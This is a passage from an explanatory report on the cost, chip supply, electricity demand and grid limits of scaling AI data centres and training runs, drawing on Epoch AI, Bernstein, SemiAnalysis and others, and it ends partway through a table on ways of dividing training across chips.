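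Those figures leave out the building and its power equipment. Developers now usually measure data centers by power, and a gigawatt is about the output of a typical nuclear plant. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein estimated the cost of a gigawatt site filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips at $35 billion. AI chips make up 39% of that, networking 13%, ordinary processors 3% and storage about 1%. Electrical and mechanical equipment accounts for nearly a third of the total, including 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers and 4% for cooling.

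Other estimates run from about $30 billion to $60 billion, partly because they define a gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs $44 billion, but that a site drawing a gigawatt in total costs closer to $30 billion, because some of its power goes to cooling and other overheads instead of servers. Newer chips also cost more. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a gigawatt of Rubin chips to require up to $47 billion. Nvidia has given a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thought reflected future, more expensive generations of chips.

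Epoch AI converts each purchase price into a yearly charge so that it can compare buildings and equipment with recurring costs such as electricity. The charge repays the price over the asset's working life and gives investors a return. It is 24% of the price for servers and network equipment, and 13% for buildings, which last longer. For a gigawatt of GB200 servers, the total is $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost at $38 billion and running costs at $0.9 billion a year, with servers accounting for 60% of the total cost.

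These figures are enough to work out an approximate bill. The two charges determine how the $38 billion divides between computing equipment and buildings. For electricity, Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71%, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

| | Up front | Per year | If the number of chips doubles |
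|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the chips | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | doubles |
| Network | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | doubles, or slightly more |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | doubles, or slightly less |
| Electricity | | $0.6 billion | doubles |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other | | $0.3 billion | doubles, or slightly less |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion | about doubles |

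Electricity is 7% of the total yearly cost, and the yearly charge for servers and network equipment is about ten times as large. Foxconn puts that charge at six times the cost of electricity, with a power bill of $1.3 billion a year.

The yearly cost depends much more on how long the chips last than on the price of power. Epoch AI's total would rise to about $13 billion a year if computing equipment lasted three years, and fall to about $7 billion if it lasted seven. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it, which is closer to the short end of that range. Owners can still use older chips for smaller models or rent them out.

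### The bill for one training run

Suppose a developer owns this site and uses all of it for one three-month run. The run's amortised cost is a quarter of the yearly bill, or $2.1 billion. To find out what that buys, we need the number of chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts in December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*. At that rate, a gigawatt runs about 500,000 chips. With 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of 0.4, the run's compute is

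500,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is eight times the estimate for Grok 4. Each dollar buys about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The developer still needs $38 billion before the run can start, or a landlord who has already spent it. Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-4, whose hardware cost about $800 million to buy, although the amortised cost of the final run was only $40 million. They charge a run for the value its hardware loses while in use. A chip loses value mainly because better ones come out, and they assume that after a year it is worth 72% of what it was. For runs much shorter than a year, the cost per chip is roughly

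value at the start × (hours of use ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

By this method, the $24 billion of new servers and network equipment in the example loses $1.9 billion in value over three months. Epoch AI's yearly charge gives about $1.5 billion for the same period, so two reasonable ways of spreading the cost of a purchase over its life can differ by about a third.

If the developer doubles the number of chips and keeps the run at three months, the bills for servers and electricity both double. Networks can cost slightly more per chip in larger clusters. In Nvidia's reference design for H100s, the network makes up 19% of a cluster's cost below 4,096 chips and 20% above, because larger clusters need a third layer of switches. The extra layer raises the whole cluster's cost per chip by just over 1%.

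Buildings may become slightly cheaper per chip as sites get larger. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* suggests that one five-gigawatt site might cost less than five separate one-gigawatt sites, since the developer would need approval for only one location. The saving is hard to estimate. An earlier version of Epoch AI's cost model gave a yearly cost of $10.8 million per megawatt for a 100-megawatt site, 27% more than the current version gives for a gigawatt site. But the current version also assumes newer servers and uses updated prices, so the difference doesn't show how much size alone saves.

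Research staff are the one large cost that doesn't have to rise with the number of chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated that they accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models, including their shares in the company. In practice, research teams have grown along with clusters. The number of listed contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, while the amortised cost of the hardware used to develop the models rose from $4 million to $90 million.

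### How quickly the largest machines have become more expensive

xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion worth of hardware, or $35,000 per chip. As the previous section mentioned, the hardware cost of such machines has grown 1.9 times a year. Pilz and colleagues calculate that on this trend the leading machine of June 2030 would have two million chips and cost $200 billion, or $100,000 per chip. Most of the increase comes from buying ten times as many chips, but each chip and its share of the other equipment would also cost nearly three times as much.

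Training costs have grown faster, at 2.4 times a year. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the length of training runs has grown 1.2 times a year. If longer runs fully explained the gap, hardware costs would have grown 2.4 / 1.2 = 2.0 times a year, close to 1.9. But when they added up the purchase price of the hardware behind the largest models, they found growth of 2.5 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.0). They attribute the mismatch to having data on different models for each calculation.

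The estimate that costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year is probably too low for company-owned machines, which matter most here, because it also covers government ones. The speed of the leading company-owned machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 in the public sector, and companies presumably had to spend more for the faster growth.

### What could make hardware cheaper

Buying twice as many chips doubles a developer's bill only if the price per chip stays the same. Bulk discounts, for example, might lower that price, but the contracts are usually secret. Rental prices give some indication of how large the discounts are. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs were about twice as high when they used cloud companies' public rental prices instead of the cost of owning the hardware. They think the public prices overstate what the largest developers pay, since those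 developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

Recent prices show a similar spread. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host put the rent for OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in 2026 at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year, which is 18% to 53% more than Epoch AI's estimate of an owner's costs. In a financial model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a price of $10 per hour for a GB200 and expect a 100-megawatt site to earn nearly $200 million a month, or about $24 billion a year per gigawatt. That is roughly twice the host's figure for the two developers. The comparison is rough because the GB200 price is assumed, but it fits the idea that large customers with long contracts get much better terms. A developer that already has those terms can't expect another such discount for doubling its order.

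Chip designers could also accept lower profits. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after paying to make the product, is about 70%, so a chip that costs $30 to make sells for $100. If the margin fell to 50%, which Bernstein considers typical of chips designed for one customer, the same chip would sell for $60. Since chips are 39% of a site's cost, this 40% price cut would lower the total by about 16%, and the same budget would buy nearly 19% more racks. Even if Nvidia gave up all of its gross profit, which Bernstein puts at 29% of spending on AI data centres, the same budget would buy only 1.4 times as much, a one-time gain equal to about one year of ordinary progress in price-performance.

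Some of the largest buyers avoid paying Nvidia's margin by designing chips themselves. Cottier and colleagues estimated that Google's first four generations of TPUs cost about $2,200 to $2,700 each to make, while equivalent chips from other companies would have sold for $9,800 to $12,100. The lower figures exclude design costs, so Google saved less than the gap suggests. In-house chips now account for a large part of the market. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. TPUs are made in TSMC's factories and need the same kind of memory as Nvidia's chips, so designing them lowers Google's costs without adding factories.

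Manufacturers may also get better at making things as they make more of them. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. If *L* is that percentage, written as a fraction, then after *d* doublings

cost = original cost × (1 − *L*)^*d*

The largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. If *L* were 20%, shipping another 20 million would cut the cost of producing each chip by 20%. Cutting it by a further 20% would take 40 million more.

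In semiconductors, much of this learning goes into improving yields. The long fall in the cost of transistors is consistent with Wright's law, since the industry made vastly more of them every decade, but it doesn't prove that higher production caused the savings. If total output grows at a steady rate, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of output also falls by a fixed percentage each year. Steady engineering progress that didn't depend on production would produce the same trend. Since the early 2010s, chip makers have produced more transistors every year, but the cost of each one has stopped falling reliably. More production may still lower the cost of newer steps such as joining chips to memory, where manufacturers have less experience, but the recent record gives little reason to expect the same for leading-edge wafers.

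### What could make hardware more expensive

Chips also get more expensive when buyers want more of them than factories can make. An AI chip needs a processor, called the logic die, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC joins the two on a base with very fine wiring, in a process called CoWoS packaging. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips.

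In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) had used over 90% of both the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of the wafers from the most advanced factories, those making 3 to 5 nm chips. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on production that year. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips each company sold by the silicon, memory and packaging in each one, and allowed for the weeks between manufacture and sale.

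TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Demand grew just as fast. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, and that the research firm TrendForce expects the shortage to ease only slightly by 2027, when TSMC plans to have added at least another 60% to its capacity.

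Memory has had the clearest effect on prices. A Micron executive said in December 2025 that the gap between memory supply and demand was the largest in 25 years. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Part of this increase came from newer chips carrying more memory. But Dell'Oro Group's *AI Infrastructure Buildouts and Memory Cost Inflation Drove Data Center Capex Higher* (2026) reports that higher memory and storage prices also substantially raised the cost of servers in the first quarter of 2026.

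The cost of a memory shortage to the buyer depends on how the chip designer sets its prices. Suppose a $100 chip costs $30 to make, all of it for components, and memory is 63% of that, or $19. If the price of memory doubles and the designer passes on only the extra $19, the chip costs 19% more and a whole site about 7% more. If the designer keeps its 70% margin, the chip costs 63% more and the site about 25% more. Processors are only 13% of component costs, so doubling the cost of every transistor would add $4 to the chip, before any markup.

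Developers who train with 16-bit numbers may get no gain in price-performance from the newest racks. Foxconn prices a rack of 72 Rubin chips at $9.1 million, and Morgan Stanley estimates about $8 million. Bernstein put the computing hardware in a GB200 rack, which also holds 72 chips, at $3.4 million. A Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 chip on 8-bit numbers but only 1.6 times as fast on 16-bit numbers, so a dollar spent on the Rubin rack buys 30% to 50% more 8-bit speed but 30% to 40% less 16-bit speed. These percentages are approximate because Bernstein and Foxconn may not have counted exactly the same equipment.

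Buyers put up with high prices partly because waiting costs more. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 12% rise in server prices reduces the value of a 100-megawatt American site by $172 million over its life, while opening a year late reduces it by $543 million. At that rate, the owner would be better off paying up to 38% more for servers than opening a year late. The model assumes high revenue from renting out chips, and a less profitable owner would have less reason to hurry.

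In 2026 the shortage spread to processors. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis writes that the largest cloud companies would spend even more if factories could make enough advanced processors and memory. It says TSMC's 3 nm generation is one of the tightest limits. AI chips were moving to that generation from 4 nm while makers of phones and personal computers were still using it. A new advanced factory takes years to build and equip, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Even with high prices in 2026, factories not already under construction therefore can't add much processor capacity before the end of the decade.

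### One buyer and the whole world

Economists call the extra expense of expanding quickly an adjustment cost. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI and the economy affect each other, includes adjustment costs for investment in compute to represent the difficulty of scaling up production. In the model, a single planner decides how much the whole economy invests, so the planner has to pay for new factories as well as chips. A real company that buys more chips can take a larger share of what existing factories make.

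A simpler formula, which is not GATE's own, shows how much this matters:

price = base price × (1 + 0.2 × hardware added this year ÷ hardware that already exists)

The 0.2 is arbitrary. Suppose the world is adding as much hardware this year as it already has, so the price is 1.2 times the base:

| Who buys more | New price (base = 1) | Increase in that buyer's bill |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer with 5% of orders doubles its order | 1.21 | 2.02× |
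| A buyer with 25% of orders doubles its order | 1.25 | 2.08× |
| Every buyer doubles its order | 1.40 | 2.33× |
| Every buyer quadruples its order | 1.80 | 6× |

A small buyer's cost rises almost in proportion to the number of chips it buys. But each larger order makes hardware slightly more expensive for everyone else, so if all buyers expand together, they raise the price they each pay. The largest AI companies are roughly in this position, since they are expanding at the same time. Some are also large enough to affect prices alone. Google, for example, holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

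The price in this formula depends on how fast the stock of hardware grows, so buyers who spread the same purchases over more years would pay less. Until 2025, the real curve can't have been very steep. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, yet the average dollar bought more performance in late 2025 than two years earlier. The shortages of 2026 suggest the curve has since steepened, though one year of high prices could also reflect demand that manufacturers didn't foresee.

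### A larger share of the same factories

AI chip makers can grow faster than the factories they depend on, for a while, by taking wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and computers:

wafers for AI = total advanced wafers × AI's share

Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold in 2025 used 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers. AI's 12% share of that is around 400,000. Without new factories, that number could rise only 8.3-fold even if AI chips used every wafer, and about fourfold if they used half.

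This kind of growth is fairly cheap. The foundry receives only 2.5% to 3% of what a GB200 site costs, according to Bernstein. Doubling the wafer price would therefore raise the site's cost by about 3%, as long as the chip designer didn't add a markup. Few phone makers could absorb a doubling of wafer prices as easily, so AI companies can usually outbid them.

The gain may not last long. Suppose a wafer's worth of AI chips becomes 1.25 times as powerful each year. To keep new computing power growing 2.5 times a year, AI would have to use twice as many wafers each year. If total output grows by 15% a year, AI's share rises as follows:

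| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of advanced wafers | 12% | 21% | 36% | 63% | 110% |

The 2025 share is Epoch AI's estimate, and the other figures follow from the assumptions. If they hold, AI would need more than the world's entire output of advanced wafers by 2029. Supply tightens sooner at 3 nm, where AI chips are concentrating, than the average for all advanced wafers suggests.

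By 2025, AI's share of packaging and HBM had passed 90%, leaving little room for it to take more of the existing output. Memory makers can still convert factories from ordinary memory to HBM, which helps explain why demand for AI chips has raised prices for phones, cars and game consoles, as Epoch AI found. Once AI has taken as much of the existing output as it can, its supply of wafers can grow only as fast as total output. If total output grows 15% a year and the computing power from each wafer grows 1.25-fold, new AI computing power would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

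## How energy use grows with more hardware

If a developer doubles the number of chips and nothing becomes more efficient, power use doubles too. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so most developers can afford the bigger bill. Getting that much power to one place is harder and can take years.

### The power of one site

To estimate a site's power, we can start with its AI chips and add everything that supports them:

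site power = number of chips × watts per chip × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4

Epoch AI derived the three factors mainly from Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems. The factor of 1.53 covers the rest of each server, such as its ordinary processors and the links between chips. The 1.14 covers other computing equipment, such as the switches between servers, and the 1.4 covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses at the site's peak load.

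In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about a million H100-equivalents in November. A GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, so the site would have about 400,000 chips if they are all GB200s. Nvidia rates each GB200 at 1,200 watts.

| | Calculation | Power so far | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 400,000 × 1,200 W | 480 MW | 480 MW |
| Rest of the servers | × 1.53 | 734 MW | 254 MW |
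| Other computing equipment | × 1.14 | 837 MW | 103 MW |
| Cooling, lighting and losses | × 1.4 | 1,172 MW | 335 MW |

The AI chips use 41% of the site's total power. The whole site needs about 30 times as much power as Aurora, a US government supercomputer with 63,744 graphics chips, which draws about 38.7 megawatts according to CSIS.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power of Abilene's computing equipment at 824 megawatts in November 2026, close to the 837 in the table. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI uses much the same method as the table when it knows how many chips a site has. Otherwise, it sometimes infers the power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

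People disagree about how many chips a gigawatt can run because some count only the power for computing equipment and others include the rest of the site. Each GB200 and its supporting computing equipment need about 2.1 kilowatts, or 2.9 kilowatts including cooling and losses. A gigawatt can therefore run about 480,000 chips if it powers only computing equipment, but about 340,000 if it powers the whole site.

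None of the three factors depends much on the number of chips, so a bigger site doesn't automatically use less energy per chip. A better building reduces energy use, but a company can make that saving only once. Epoch AI assumes a cooling factor of 1.2 instead of 1.4 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which reduces the total by 14%.

### Why moving data uses so much energy

To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge or discharge the wire, and longer wires take more energy. Smaller transistors make arithmetic circuits more compact, but a wire from one side of a large chip to the other stays about as long as before.

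Engineers still quote the energy figures that Mark Horowitz of Stanford published in 2014 for a 45 nm chip. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers took 3.7 picojoules, and fetching them from main memory took at least 1,300 picojoules, or about 350 times as much.

Google engineers updated the comparison for 7 nm chips in 2021. The multiplication used about 1.3 picojoules, and fetching both numbers from high-bandwidth memory used 250 to 450. Memory had improved a great deal, mainly because high-bandwidth memory sits right next to the processor, but fetching the numbers still used at least about 200 times as much energy as multiplying them.

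AI chips can afford this because large matrices let them use each number many times. When a chip multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices, it fetches only one pair of numbers for every *n* multiplications. With the lower of Google's memory figures, the energy per multiplication is

1.3 + 250 ÷ *n* picojoules

If *n* is 1, almost all of the energy goes into fetching data. If *n* is 1,000, fetching it adds only 0.25 picojoules, about a fifth of the energy the multiplication uses.

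Real chips do worse than this because a large matrix doesn't fit next to the arithmetic circuits. The chip has to move pieces of it through several layers of on-chip memory, and each move takes energy. This is consistent with Dally's measurements on Nvidia's experimental chip, where arithmetic used less than half of the energy.

Training on many chips requires sending data between them, over wires and optical cables much longer than the wires on a chip. Chips also draw power while they wait for data, so a slow network wastes electricity as well as time.

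### How fast power use has grown

Epoch AI tracked the largest AI data centre by computing capacity from August 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 was about to open. The record doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity doubled every ten months over roughly the same period, which is about 2.3 times a year. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in computing per watt:

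3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4

On a logarithmic scale, more power accounts for 70% of the growth in capacity and better efficiency for 30%.

An older data set shows a similar split. According to Epoch AI's summary, Pilz and colleagues' study of AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 found that the speed of the leading machines grew 2.5 times a year while their power needs doubled each year. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of 1.25 a year, which accounts for 24% of the growth in speed.

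| | Computing capacity, per year | Power, per year | Computing per watt, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site, since mid-2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× | 1.4× |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 2× | 1.25× |

The recent trend in computing capacity is based on only ten observations in less than two years, from the five sites that held the record. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to reflect the uncertainty in each estimate, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. If the true rate were 2.3x, the extra power would explain all of the growth, without any gain in efficiency. The site with the most computing capacity isn't always the one with the most power, so the records for capacity and power don't describe the same list of sites.

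Epoch AI separately estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, which matches the factor of 1.4. But Epoch calculated most sites' computing capacity by multiplying their power by the efficiency of the chips they probably use, so the two figures would agree fairly well even if the power estimates were wrong.

The power capacity of the largest sites may soon grow more slowly. The largest site in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. If that figure doubled every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by May 2028. But the largest site that Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have 2,263 megawatts.

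More efficient chips could offset some of the growth in energy use. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents on 1,632 megawatts in 2028, almost twice as many per megawatt as Abilene. But these figures are based on 8-bit speed, so a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers might gain much less.

Such projections go out of date quickly. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100-equivalents) until the second half of 2027. By November 2026, its figure for the largest known site was already 1.5 million.

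### What the electricity costs

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for data centres, the bill is

1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $730 million

Many customers pay more. In a chart of the average American electricity price since 2000, Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, shows it moving between roughly 15 and 20 cents after inflation. The other costs of the one-gigawatt site in the previous section come to about $7.9 billion a year, so electricity's share is:

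| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity for one gigawatt-year | Share of the site's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8.34 cents | $0.73 billion | 8% |
| 15 cents | $1.31 billion | 14% |
| 20 cents | $1.75 billion | 18% |

(The earlier estimate of 7% was for a site that used about 0.8 gigawatts on average.)

The price of electricity would have to rise from 8.34 cents to more than a dollar per kilowatt-hour to double the cost of running the site. When the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues is scaled up to a gigawatt, opening a year late costs about as much as seven years of electricity.

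Data centres can also push up electricity prices for everyone else. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to the data-centre buildout, Ostrovsky reports, though some observers blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts instead. Households notice such increases much more than AI companies do, which explains some of the political opposition to data centres.

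### Why power can still run short

Before a large new customer or power plant can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of electricity and whether the network needs upgrades. These studies are backlogged. Works in Progress, a magazine, reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and that this later rose to 55 months. A company can build a data centre faster than that. Epoch AI found that the largest projects take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt.

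New power plants are also slow to build. In the SemiAnalysis report *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) estimate that gas turbines and large transformers each take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months in the past. A new gas plant therefore takes at least four years instead of two. They expect the United States to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas power a year in 2026 and 2027.

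Solar and battery capacity are each growing faster, by more than 20 gigawatts a year, but a grid operator can't count on all of it. Solar farms all produce power at about the same time of day, so each new one does less to prevent a shortage after sunset. A four-hour battery helps with a four-hour shortage but not a much longer one. After adjusting for these limits, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the country adds only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year. They expect data centres alone to add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026.

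They measure the resulting shortage as headroom:

headroom = dependable supply − peak demand − required reserves

By one estimate, the US will run out of spare power capacity by 2027. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, already fell short in its capacity auction for 2027 and 2028. It secured reserves of 14.4% against a target of 20%, a gap of about 6.5 gigawatts, which is enough to power five or six sites like Abilene.

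A grid with negative headroom may still be able to supply more data centres, because the formula compares supply with demand at the worst moments of the year, and there is plenty of spare power the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut back at peak times enough to reduce their yearly electricity use by 0.25%. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a Duke University report that puts the potential at roughly 100 gigawatts without new power plants or lines.

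Cutting a site's yearly energy use by 0.25% is equivalent to switching it off for 22 hours. If the owner loses the same share of the site's yearly cost, the loss for a gigawatt site is about $21 million, far less than a long delay would cost. The obstacles are technical and contractual. A training run needs steady power, and Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be making such cuts if it were easy.

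So far, developers have more often avoided the wait by generating their own power next to the site, usually from gas. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days this way. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. One reason is that utilities often miss their dates. A utility might promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later delay delivery to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

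On-site power used to be too expensive because data centres needed near-perfect reliability, which requires a lot of spare equipment. AI developers tolerate more interruptions. At many of its AI data centres, Meta aims for only 99% uptime and has no backup generators. Backup generators cost about $1 million per megawatt, so leaving them out saves about $1 billion on a gigawatt site.

SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of this market to companies and investors, so it has some interest in making the change look dramatic. But it also reports evidence against a hard limit. Manufacturers of engines and fuel cells have expanded quickly, and getting around the shortage of large turbines "proved far easier than many had feared".

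### Bans and pauses

Local opposition can block a site even when the developer has found power. On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in the United States. It pauses permits for sites that draw 50 megawatts or more for up to a year (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). By the formula above, 50 megawatts can power about 17,000 GB200 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run now needs.

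At the time, large projects in New York, including data centres, were seeking grid connections for more than 12 gigawatts. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) also reports that lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier that year, but it never took effect.

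Most of the bans are local. Hunter (2026) reports in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* that more than 300 were in force across 45 states in early November, according to a count by a research lab affiliated with the University of Virginia. The lab recorded 73 new bans in June but only 28 in September, and the most common length was one year. A federal law that President Trump signed on 3 December speeds up federal permits for infrastructure. It helps power plants more than data centres, which typically don't need a federal permit.

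Local data center bans have had little effect so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. Developers can often choose another county, and the largest projects under construction already have their permits. The effect could grow, because a pause on permits in 2026 mostly affects sites that would have opened in 2028 or after.

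### Is power a ceiling or a price?

CSIS, a think tank, thinks power now limits AI progress more than chips do. Its proposed "Watt's Law" is a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. Efficiency is measured in tokens per joule, so better networks and software count as well as better chips. Another CSIS paper, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, argues that "speed-to-power", or how quickly a site can get electricity for its chips, matters most.

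As supporting evidence, CSIS quotes a 2024 investor presentation in which ASML warned that energy use could limit training. ASML knows the chip industry well, but the warning also helps its business, because it sells the machines that make smaller, more efficient transistors.

Computing speed always equals power multiplied by efficiency, but it also equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each one, so Watt's Law doesn't by itself show that power is the limit. The first formula is more useful if there isn't enough electricity to run the available chips, and the second if there aren't enough chips to fill the finished buildings.

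Ostrovsky, by contrast, thinks American power supply will probably keep up. Electricity is cheap compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can usually also pay for gas turbines, solar panels or batteries. American power generation had been flat for decades, but so had demand, and prices had barely changed after inflation. The lack of growth is therefore poor evidence that suppliers couldn't have built more.

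The record since 2024 mostly supports Ostrovsky. The power of the largest site grew by a factor of 2.3 a year while people were already warning about grid connections, and the shortages of memory and advanced wafers in 2026 suggest that buyers could still find power for new chips. CSIS has a stronger case on timing. Transformers and transmission lines take time to build, so a company that orders too late may have to wait even if it would pay ten times the usual price.

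The argument that power is cheap also weakens as the totals grow. Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue, while all of American industry used 120 gigawatts on average in 2025. One developer can get a gigawatt by outbidding other customers, but the whole AI industry can't get 100 gigawatts unless somebody builds new supply. A frontier training run might need 10 gigawatts by then, more than the roughly 7 gigawatts that the largest American power plant can produce. Ostrovsky expects developers to respond by connecting several data centres with fibre-optic cable and training one model across all of them.

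### How much more efficient computing could become

Better efficiency reduces the need for new power, but companies have already made some of the easiest gains. In the 2010s, many saved energy by moving from their own inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centres. Mytton (2026) points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI developers start out in efficient data centres. They therefore have to find savings in chips, software and scheduling instead.

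Some simple limits show how much is left in the present design. If cooling and electrical losses fell to nothing, a site with a factor of 1.4 could do 1.4 times as much computing with the same power. If a chip like Dally's experimental one also spent no energy on anything except arithmetic, the total gain would be

1.4 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 3

No engineer can achieve all of that gain, which would equal little more than three years of progress at the recent rate of 1.4 times a year. Further gains would have to come from arithmetic that uses less energy, through better transistors, lower voltages or numbers with fewer bits.

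Rubin shows that large gains in efficiency are still possible. Abilene's peak speed works out to about 0.85 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, so Nvidia's Rubin site, at 1.6 trillion, would be nearly twice as efficient. The true gain is probably smaller, because Nvidia seems to assume lower overheads than Epoch AI does.

The physical limit on energy efficiency is much further away. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A GB200 uses about 0.5 picojoules for each 16-bit operation, more than 100 million times as much. Ordinary chips cannot close most of this gap, because one operation switches thousands of transistors, and each needs enough energy for its signal to be reliably distinguished from thermal noise. The chip also uses energy to charge its wires and loses some to leakage.

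In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that, with these losses included, conventional chips could become at most roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as the processors of the time, measured on 4-bit arithmetic. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, chips would reach that limit around 2039. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how short the wires can get and how little energy a reliable switch needs. But an error of a factor of two in either direction would move the date by only about two years.

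## What is lost when more chips share one training run

Doubling the number of chips about doubles the cost and the power draw, but it doubles the useful work only if the chips spend no larger share of their time waiting. Chips that share a training run constantly exchange results, and one broken chip can stop all the others. Time lost to exchanges and stoppages lowers the run's utilisation.

### Ways to divide a run

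A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large matrices of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through all the layers and compare the model's predictions with the actual text. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter. After adjusting the parameters, they start the next step with the new values.

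Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, analyse four ways to split this work, which developers usually combine:

| Division | What each group of chips handles | What the groups exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | Its own share of the batch, with a full copy of the model | Gradients for every parameter | Once per step |
| Within layers | A piece of every matrix | Partial results of each multiplication | Several times per layer |
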